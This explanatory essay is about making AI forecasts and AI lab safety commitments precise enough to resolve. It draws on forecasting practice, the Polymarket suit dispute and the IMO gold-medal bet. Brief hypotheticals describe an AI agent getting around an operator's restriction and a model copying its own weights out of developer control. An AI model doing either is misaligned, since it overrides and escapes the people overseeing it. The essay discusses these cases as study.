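# Making AI safety predictions and lab commitments precise enough to be held to

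## How forecasters write questions that can be settled

Forecasters put probabilities on future events and then check them against what happened. They do this for points on public websites, for money on prediction markets, and for governments that want earlier warning of wars and crises. After decades of argument over who had been right, they have become fairly good at writing questions that both sides will settle the same way. They call the written conditions that decide the answer *resolution criteria*, and they say that a question "resolves" yes or no.

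Statements about artificial intelligence (AI) seldom come with such conditions. Researchers and company heads predict what AI systems will be able to do, and the companies that build the most capable systems publish promises about the precautions they will take. The wording largely determines whether anyone can later show that a prediction failed or that a company broke a promise.

Two people could read the claim "AI systems will soon have goals of their own" today and honestly disagree in two years about whether it came true. Suppose that by then an AI agent told to finish a piece of software has done so by getting around a restriction its operators set. One reader thinks the claim has come true, because nobody gave the agent the aim of getting around the restriction. The other thinks the agent's only goal was the one its user typed in, and that it took a bad route to it. More facts about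 the agent would not settle the disagreement, because the two readers differ on what a goal is. They may also differ on what "soon" means.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities and are scored for accuracy, has met this problem many times. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a near copy of the claim ("Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?") among questions that have trouble passing the *clairvoyance test*, which Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what the author meant. A clairvoyant who had watched the agent's every step would still have to ask what counts as a goal. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" has the same defect, since governments now rarely declare war and prefer to speak of special military operations.

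### What vague words hide

Loose wording can hide disagreement even from the people who wrote it. In March 1951, American intelligence officials concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

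Kent's remedy was a short table that tied phrases to numbers. It ran from "almost certain", at about 93 percent, give or take 6, through phrases such as "probable", at about 75 percent, give or take 12, down to "almost certainly not", at about 7 percent. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted. He granted them one good point, that many readers are poets too and will take away only a general impression however exact the writer has been. Kent also had a less flattering explanation for phrases like "serious possibility", which was that they let a writer seem to say something definite without being responsible for it.

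For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark sent intelligence offices a list of 41 expressions and asked respondents to choose the odds that each one conveyed. Policy staffs received a simplified version. Wark received replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, and counted a consensus where at least 70 percent of respondents chose odds within ten points of the most common answer. Among analysts, "probably" easily met this standard, with 90 percent choosing odds within ten points of the most common answer, which was 75 percent. "Serious possibility" fell short, with only 49 percent of analysts near the most common answer, as did "possibly", with 53 percent. The policy officers, who read such estimates, consistently assigned lower odds than the analysts did.

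The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that people who disliked numbers had not replied. Still, respondents reached a consensus on what sixteen of the 41 expressions meant, so the poets were too pessimistic about ordinary language. Some words have a fairly stable meaning, but writers cannot tell which ones by introspection.

A numerical probability would have made the Yugoslav estimate clear, since everyone had roughly the same event in mind. The claim about AI goals also needs a definition of the event, because two readers could both write down 65 percent and be forecasting different things.

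Vagueness also causes problems after the event, and the main evidence for this comes from Tetlock. At a meeting of a US National Research Council committee in 1984, Tetlock noticed how flatly the experts contradicted one another about the future of the Cold War, and then spent twenty years collecting political and economic forecasts. According to Tim Mack, the project gathered 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, and a high share proved partly or wholly wrong whatever the expert's specialty. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, which *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting.

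Tetlock also went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed, and few thought they had been wrong in any way that mattered. Some said that the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said that a condition of their forecast had never been met. A few said they had made the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded were much less interested in how close they had come to being wrong.

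Any of these defenses may be true. An expert who gave an event a 20 percent chance was not refuted when it occurred. Tetlock's experts could still be held to their forecasts because they had given probabilities for defined outcomes, so their misses were on record before they tried to explain them. Without that record, an expert can skip the explanation and claim that the old statement meant something that did come true. This is *reinterpretation*, and a sentence about AI systems "having goals" leaves plenty of room for it.

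### The parts of a question

Replacing a broad idea with something people can observe is called *operationalization*. One attempt at the claim about goals might run as follows:

> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), will an AI model copy its complete weights to a computer outside its developer's control, without any person instructing it to? The answer is yes if the developer or the UK AI Security Institute confirms such a copy in a report published by March 31, 2028. A panel of three named people decides the answer. If the institute has closed, reports by its successor count. Copying inside a simulated network built for a test does not count.

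A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. The event is the copying, and the threshold is a complete copy. The question also has a period for the event, a later deadline for the evidence, and a source. The three named people are the *adjudicator*, the person or body that decides whether the conditions were met. The last two sentences cover cases that could otherwise cause a dispute.

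Each part of a question guards against a problem that has come up before. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates because readers can't interpret a phrase such as "in the next 100 years" once they forget when it was written. Question writers should list fallback sources because agencies sometimes stop publishing data. The headline should match the criteria, because many people read only the headline. Metaculus also warns against questions that depend on a particular person saying particular words. It considers "When will the losing candidate concede?" a bad question because a politician under pressure will choose soft phrases, and forecasters will argue over whether they amount to a concession. A company that must announce whether its own product is dangerous faces the same pressure.

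On Metaculus, only the site's administrators may resolve a question, not the person who wrote it. Some prediction markets instead leave disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token. Once a question is open to forecasts, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text and normally notes any change publicly.

### How questions go wrong

The most obvious fault in a forecasting question is an ambiguous term. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which different researchers use for quite different levels of ability. Everyday words can be ambiguous too. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. They had to bring in an arbiter because, as the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly",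 "sell" and "restaurant" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away.

A question can also have clear terms but fail to cover a possible result. Suppose it resolves yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people do. These criteria don't cover an article that finds the software makes fewer errors than people in a few domains but more in most.

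*Spurious resolution* is the opposite problem, where the criteria give a definite answer that doesn't reflect what the question was meant to find out. *Best practices for question writing* imagines a question about whether a government will have nationalized an AI lab by 2024. The US government takes over Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, and the question resolves yes because Ford has a research division for self-driving cars. Another example adapts a real question about a fatal incident in the South China Sea, where several states dispute the waters. A warship that ran over a fishing boat by accident would have been enough for a yes. The original question came from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran in a four-year tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched that tournament in 2011, according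 to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019).

A question can also resolve fairly but be uninformative, because the answer depends on something incidental. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is learning to handle physical situations might ask when a program without built-in knowledge will beat people at the video game Angry Birds. A careful forecaster will find that hardly anyone enters the yearly competition any more, and so will forecast whether some well-funded team takes an interest. *Best practices for question writing* calls this a trivial pathway. The invented question about copied weights has the same problem. It resolves yes only if a report is published, and the developer may prefer not to publish, so forecasters would partly be predicting whether the developer would disclose what happened.

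A badly chosen threshold causes a similar problem. "When will machines be able to do 100 percent of jobs?" may have a very different answer from the same question at 99.999 percent, because machines could remain unable to do a few odd jobs for reasons nobody cares about.

Professionals make these mistakes regularly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Metaculus questions that end in *annulment*, meaning cancellation because nobody can settle them fairly, at about 8 percent. The paper estimates a rate of about 4 percent for its own system, in which AI agents write questions and other AI agents vet them. The comparison somewhat favors the AI system. Its figure comes from 3 annulments in a checked sample of 100, which leaves a range of roughly 1 to 8 percent. Its questions also ran for less than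 three months, while Metaculus accepts questions that look ten or more years ahead, and longer-range questions require their writers to anticipate more.

### Scores, and questions that reward misreporting

One more fault becomes visible only with a scoring rule in hand. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 percent:

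Yes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
No: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and reports 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100 percent instead raises the expected score to 0.30, and every other departure from 70 percent raises it too. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

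A scoring rule stops rewarding honest forecasts if the forecaster expects no score in one of the outcomes. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example "Will the world end in 2024?" A person who believes the chance is 5 percent does best to enter the lowest figure the site allows, because they won't be penalized for it if the world ends. The forecasts on such a question would look reassuring whatever the forecasters believed. This matters for AI because some of the predictions people most want to test concern human extinction.

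Bosse and colleagues used the Brier score to rank AI models on their 1,499 questions, about 29 percent of which resolved yes. A forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 29 percent every time would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. The score has parts that measure *calibration*, which is whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and *refinement*, which is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. Gemini 3 Pro led mainly on refinement.

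An adjudicator's reading of a question can change a score much more than these differences do. If two reasonable readings give opposite answers, a forecaster who said 80 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04 under one and 0.64 under the other, even though the forecaster's skill and the events are the same.

### The wording or the intent

Question writers cannot foresee everything, so someone will eventually have to choose between what the criteria literally require and what the writer wanted to know. On the betting exchange TradeSports, for example, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a given date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation by the US Department of Defense, which regarded the details as secret and would not comment. TradeSports settled the contract as no, and its spokesman told traders they had a duty to know the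 rules.

There is a serious case for that result, though many people find it absurd. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters who have never met rely on the text, and the larger and more varied the group, the less they can count on a shared sense of what the author meant. If an administrator may set the text aside, a careful reader can lose points through no fault of their own. A fixed text also guards against bias in the judge, who may have friends or money involved, or opinions about the question.

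The case for intent is that people who use the forecasts want to know whether the missile flew. Adding detail can make a question less useful for that, because each new condition is another place where the wording may not match the purpose. A question about whether a numbered bill will pass the Senate with 51 votes is clear, but it resolves no if Congress enacts the same text as part of a different bill. Accountants have long had a similar argument over American standards, which lean toward detailed rules that clever firms learn to get around, and international standards, which lean toward general principles and leave more to professional judgment.

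A common compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear, even if the result disappoints, and the author's intent where it is not. This is of limited help in a dispute, because the parties usually disagree about whether the wording was clear. Metaculus combines the two approaches. Administrators follow the text whenever they can. When a question relies on a named source, they assume that the author wanted the true answer and treat the source as a stand-in for it, unless the author stated otherwise. Under that policy, the missile question might well have resolved yes. If the facts are clear but the criteria do not fit them, administrators annul the question. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people named in the criteria whose decision is final.

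Annulling a question erases the score of anyone who predicted the outcome, so it isn't neutral. Reading the question strictly still seems the better default for a three-month question among strangers with money at stake. But for questions about AI that close in a decade, a stated purpose and a trusted judge are likely to work better than a page of definitions, because the question's vocabulary may be obsolete by then.

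### Questions that are worth settling

Forecasters can most easily write clear questions about things that somebody already counts. The IARPA tournament, for example, asked whether Japan's Nikkei share index would close above 9,500. The answer would be indisputable, but few people outside finance needed it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity, lists this trade-off between rigor and relevance first among its ten challenges and states that "Rigor is not enough". In their list of desirable qualities for questions, Bosse and colleagues make unambiguous resolution a primary aim and usefulness for decisions a secondary one, which is reasonable for a test of AI forecasters but less so for a guide to policy.

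Forecasters usually break a broad question into several narrower ones. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's rankings of economic output, whether the dollar will cease to be the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200 percent of output. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly. Several proxies are less likely to mislead than one, but someone still has to decide how much each counts, which can revive the original disagreement. For example, a person who thinks American power rests on alliances won't be persuaded by any of the three.

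The question about copied weights is also a proxy, and a fairly weak one. A model might copy itself because of a badly written instruction file, without having any real goal. Another might pursue aims its developers never intended and have no use for a copy. A yes would still be worth knowing about, but neither answer would settle the original claim.

### Promises with the same parts

AI companies often make safety promises as *if-then commitments*, which require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a *capability threshold*. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, works through an example about weapons of mass destruction. Companies put these commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy on testing for and reducing severe risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling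 Policy is one example.

Conditional commitments are politically attractive because people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can sign the same one. The second group expects to have to do little beyond the testing. These commitments also have nearly all the parts of a forecast question.

| Part | Forecast question on copied weights | Carnegie Endowment's example commitment |
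|---|---|---|
| Event | A model copies its weights out of its developer's control | A model can advise a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction |
| Threshold | The copy is complete | The novice has a substantial chance of success, for instance over 10 percent, with perhaps $50,000 and six months |
| Date | Calendar year 2027 | None; the protections fall due when a model has the ability |
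| Source | Published reports | Tests of the model's abilities |
| Adjudicator | A panel named in advance | The company at first, later perhaps outside auditors |
| Unforeseen cases | Successor bodies count; simulations do not | An escape clause, for instance if a rival without such protections is close to building a more capable model |

A commitment raises two questions: whether the threshold was crossed, and whether the protections were good enough. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a determined user must "reliably fail" to get the advice, and it must be "highly unlikely" that terrorists could obtain the weights. Kent would have asked for numerical odds in place of these phrases. The example also doesn't define how much damage counts as catastrophic.

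The trigger is also hard to observe. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give novices the model, money and time and see whether they built a weapon. Developers therefore use proxies, most often sets of questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but a good result is much less informative, and somebody has to judge whether the model has reached it. To allow for this, a company can bring in the protections early, when tests suggest that the ability is near.

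The big difference between a promise and a forecast is that whoever makes a promise is supposed to influence the outcome. Forecasting sites treat it as a defect when participants can influence the result. By one trader's account, someone betting on how many posts the rapper Soulja Boy would make in a week paid him to delete some, and the market moved sharply. A company can keep its promise by building the protections in time or by holding the model back, but it can also choose an easier test or read a borderline result in its own favor.

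The company also controls the text of its promise. Metaculus does not let question authors resolve questions, and it resists edits once forecasts are in, but a company that has made a voluntary promise can publish a new version whenever it likes. Sometimes it should. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and predicts that many current tests will look ill-conceived within a year or two. But outsiders may struggle to tell a revision that corrects a bad test from one that removes an inconvenient duty, particularly if only the company compares the old wording with the new. The primer concludes that voluntary promises will probably not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that the approach will eventually need qualified outside auditors and the backing of law.

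## The Polymarket dispute over Zelensky's suit

Polymarket is a website where people bet on public events with cryptocurrency. A share in "yes" or "no" pays $1 if that answer wins and nothing if it loses, so the price of a share is roughly the probability traders give that answer. In 2025, traders bet $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. They disagreed about whether he had, even though everyone could see photographs of what he wore.

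Zelensky had worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. When a reporter in the Oval Office asked in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear one after the war. That made the market "essentially a leveraged bet on peace", according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Overview*, part of an independent handbook about the site. Polymarket opened a first market in April, with a deadline at the end of May, and "yes" traded at about 6 cents. On May 28 Zelensky appeared in Berlin in a black jacket and trousers. The press paid little attention, and that market resolved no.

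A second market would resolve to yes if Zelensky "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025", according to the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* The rules counted only authentic pictures taken and released in that period, excluding anything made or altered with AI, but did not define "suit". They ended, "The resolution source will be a consensus of credible reporting."

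On June 24 Zelensky went to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie. PolymarketGuide identifies this as the outfit he had worn in Berlin. This time the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post all called it a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. So did Polymarket Intel, an account that Polymarket soon relabeled as "community run". DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reported that most outlets covering the appearance used the word.

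### How UMA settles a dispute

On its international site, Polymarket leaves disputed markets to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. UMA describes the system as "optimistic", because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. On Polymarket a dispute goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the answer by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
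3. A first challenge only restarts the process with a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
4. Token holders who have locked up, or staked, their tokens submit secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. Each token carries one vote.
5. An answer wins if it receives at least 65 percent of the staked tokens. Otherwise the vote moves to another round.
6. Holders who chose a losing answer, or did not vote, forfeit a little of their stake to the majority. UMA's *DVM 2.0* puts the penalty at 0.1 percent per vote.

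Polymarket says that only 0.21 percent of its markets went to a vote in the year to May 2026. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. The paper treats these as harmless disputes about timing, but not all of them are, because the suit market produced two such results while people were arguing about the meaning of a word.

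Somebody proposed "yes" the day after the summit, and others challenged it. Voters then had the option of "no suit yet", since Zelensky still had several days in which to put on a more conventional one. PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of all three votes, in percent of the tokens cast:

| Dispute | Yes | Not yet | No | Unknown, split 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
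| June 25 | 7.26 | 92.74 | – | – |
| June 30 | 6.00 | 93.76 | 0.24 | – |
| July 4 | 5.44 | 1.30 | 93.25 | 0.02 |

The market resolved "no" on July 8. An earlier "yes" was only a proposal, and challengers stopped it before anyone was paid. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* nonetheless described the outcome as a reversal of an original "yes".

More than 57 percent of the $242 million was traded in the last six days, when nothing Zelensky wore could still affect the answer and people were betting on how the voters would decide. "Yes" never rose above 20 cents in those six days, and the most successful account on the "no" side made $7.93 million, according to PolyCoach's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*.

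### The case for each answer

Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, compiled more than 14 pages of press coverage in support of "yes". He argued that voters' own views on tailoring were irrelevant because the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit". The menswear writer Derek Guy concluded that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit but did not look the way most people expect a suit to look (Peaster, 2025, *Polymarket's Suit Saga*).

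Supporters of "no" pointed to the unusual cut of the jacket and the missing tie. Their better argument was that the first market had resolved "no" even though Zelensky wore the same clothes in Berlin before its deadline, so traders who relied on that ruling could reasonably expect the same result again. "No" also suited the purpose of the bet, since the war was still going on and Zelensky had not gone back to the conventional suits he wore before it.

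The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. If press reports decide whether the clothes count as a suit, the same clothes can fail in May and pass in June, because hardly anyone described them in May. The precedent is strong if voters decide for themselves what a suit is, but then the sentence about credible reporting has no effect. Based on the text alone, "yes" had the better case.

That sentence was vague. It didn't specify which outlets counted, how many would make a consensus, or whether a passing mention was enough. A journalist who writes "black suit" under a photograph is not ruling on a definition. On July 1, shortly before the second vote, Polymarket announced that "a consensus of credible reporting has not confirmed that Zelenskyy has worn a suit". This baffled many "yes" bettors, who had collected headlines that called the outfit a suit. Polymarket had named a source to settle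 the question, but people now argued about what counted as a consensus, and somebody still had to use judgment to decide.

Metaculus treats a named source as a stand-in for the truth. Under that policy, the answer would still have depended on the undefined word "suit", and Metaculus' administrators might well have annulled the question. UMA's voters could have split the money evenly between the two sides, but almost none of them chose to.

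A more precise rule would have been easy to write. For example, the market could have resolved "yes" if at least two of the BBC, Reuters and The New York Times called Zelensky's clothes a suit in a news report. That rule would have quickly produced a "yes", though people who had bet on the war continuing would have lost because of how journalists described his clothes. Requiring a tie would have produced a "no" just as quickly. Either rule would have prevented most of the argument, but the market's author would first have had to decide whether the market was about clothing or peace.

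### Voters with something to gain

UMA's penalty gives voters a reason to agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. *SoK* (2025), a study of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people choose the face they expect others to choose. The system works when the truth is obvious, because voters who cannot coordinate will all expect one another to pick it. When the truth is unclear, they look for other signals. In the suit market they had the earlier ruling, and then Polymarket's statement. Someone who thought the outfit was a suit would still have done best to vote that it wasn't, so a 93 percent majority doesn't show that voters with 93 percent of the voting power believed the answer.

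Voters debate open disputes on the chat platform Discord, even though secret ballots are supposed to stop them from copying one another. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a market on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had. A voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced a "yes" on Discord, and the odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5 percent. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting", dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "no".

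Voters may also have bets on the outcome they are deciding. A holder with $100,000 of staked tokens loses $100 for voting with the minority, while 10,000 winning shares pay $10,000. A small holder can seldom change the result alone, so the temptation to vote for one's own bet matters mainly for large holders. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and that thirteen wallets were enough to pass the 65 percent threshold.

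UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the suit vote, and The Defiant reported no proof that anyone had. He argues that token holders want the token to keep its value, and that a rigged system would make it worthless. Holders must also wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they could not sell before the price fell. These incentives are a reasonable defense against a vote that contradicts a plain fact, but they offer less protection when the wording supports two answers, because a self-interested vote then looks the same as an honest one.

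A market can resolve wrongly even when the facts are clear. In March 2025 traders had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reported that the odds of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent within about a day and the market resolved to "yes", although the two countries had reached no official agreement. Suspicion fell on a holder of about 1.3 million UMA tokens who had voted "yes". Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". The motive is unclear, since nobody seems to have made a large profit. A better definition would probably not have saved the losers' money, because the vote contradicted clear facts.

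Better evidence on conflicts of interest came in May 2026. Devor reviewed a random sample of 50 disputes and found voters with live bets on the market they were judging in 36 of them. In every case they voted the way they had bet. Corrupt voters would do this, but so would honest ones, who presumably bet on the answer they believed. Lambur replied that these votes had not changed any result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found such voters in only about one dispute in five and linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.

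One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to the practice and defended it. Scout told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point, since people with money at stake read the rules closely. But a losing bettor can't tell a careful reading from a self-interested one, and has good reason to distrust both. An *adjudicator* with a stake in the answer is therefore a weakness, however well the question is written. AI companies that judge their own safety promises have the same problem.

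### Larger disputes in 2026

In August 2025, in the first reform after the suit affair, UMA limited who could propose answers on Polymarket to an approved list, which had 37 members according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). Anyone could still challenge a proposal, and the reform did not address the wording of markets or the voters. It was meant to reduce careless and premature proposals, but disputes kept growing with the site. More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between the start of 2026 and mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

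In June a market on peace between the United States and Iran tested whether fuller rules would help. Traders had put more than $345 million into contracts on whether and when the two countries would make peace, including over $120 million on a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. This time the rules defined the key term. An agreement had to say outright that the fighting was over or would stop for good, or otherwise make clear that the two countries had reached a "lasting end to hostilities" (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, 2026). The governments then announced a memorandum that included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear program to further talks. Trump said the bombing would resume if he didn't like it. While voting was still open, more than 99 percent of the votes were for "yes", and "yes" won. The definition narrowed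 the dispute but didn't end it, because the memorandum didn't clearly fit any case that whoever wrote the rules had imagined.

In another June dispute, traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Traders argued that it sold some before the deadline, but it disclosed the sale only afterward, and the market resolved no. A separate deadline for evidence would have settled whether the late disclosure counted. In The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 accused Polymarket of changing the rules while the market was open, which bound UMA's voters to enforce the new text.

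Polymarket also tightened its conduct rules in March 2026, banning self-dealing and barring users from markets where they could directly influence the event, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. UMA voters influence the ruling on an event, which is not obviously the same as influencing the event. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* reported that UMA's developer, Risk Labs, had paused its promised voting reforms. By October Polymarket was testing a new version of its system with "modular oracles", according to Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*. These might eventually let it settle markets by other means. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports that a lawsuit filed by July 2026 alleges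 that the existing process is open to manipulation.

Polymarket's newer American platform does not use UMA. Its rival Kalshi has never relied on outside voters and keeps the final say on every market. Kalshi told Devor that its contracts have provisions "for all possible event scenarios". But in February 2026, both companies had to rule on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly. Kalshi called the appearance ambiguous, and Polymarket paid out.

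## The bet on an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, argued at length in writing about how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive. They gave different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Both could check the outcome, and they bet their reputations on it instead of money. An AI did reach the gold standard, and Christiano confirmed it without a dispute like the one over whether Zelensky wore a suit. But the result was only loosely related to the argument that led to the bet.

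Christiano expected AI to develop as computers, airplanes and solar panels did, with many firms improving on one another's work. He thought the world economy would grow extraordinarily fast for some years before AI could escape human control. Yudkowsky thought life might go on much as usual until AI suddenly became capable enough to end human life. The difference matters for safety because gradual change leaves more time to notice and fix mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had a similar debate in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

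### Finding something to disagree about

The two theories differ much more about the last years before very powerful AI than about the years just ahead. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train, or fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect those either. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano reported that they had also looked for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

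The olympiad was convenient because forecasters already had a question about it. High school students from more than 100 countries attempt six problems over two days, for up to seven points each, and about 8 percent of them win gold. The IMO Grand Challenge had set the goal of building an AI that could win gold too. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of this by 2025 at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs.

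Christiano's post recorded two predictions:

- Gold medal: an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano was below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16.
- Hardest problem: an AI built before the contest can solve "the single hardest problem", in the same years and under the same conditions. Christiano was below 4 percent. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

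Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

Readers who knew the contest replied that a problem can be hard for students and easy for a program. One of them, who had served on the jury of a similar competition in Romania, thought a program with special methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the combinatorics in problem 6.

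### The results of July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their AI system had scored 35 out of 42 points, the cutoff for gold. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, five of them with perfect scores, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

OpenAI gave an experimental language model two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. The model did not answer problem 6. Three former IMO medalists graded its proofs. OpenAI had not arranged for official grading, and it published the result soon after the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account by one of the contest's graders, describes how employees of another AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions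 there.

Google DeepMind had the contest's coordinators grade its model's proofs by the criteria they used for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the model kept to the students' time limit. The company had given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips for the IMO.

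The coordinators could vouch for the proofs but not for how the system had produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that students would also do far better if a team leader could give them hints or submit only the best of six attempts at each problem.

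Christiano had addressed some of these objections shortly before the contest, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the bet. He said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A system could write many candidate proofs if it chose one itself and finished in time, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Outsiders could not check that last condition, so the bet relied partly on trust in the companies.

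Yudkowsky had therefore been closer on the gold medal, while the "hardest problem" prediction came out as Christiano expected. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so neither of Christiano's exceptions applied. One did apply in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems that year, including problem 6 but not problem 3. They also took two to three days to produce their answers.

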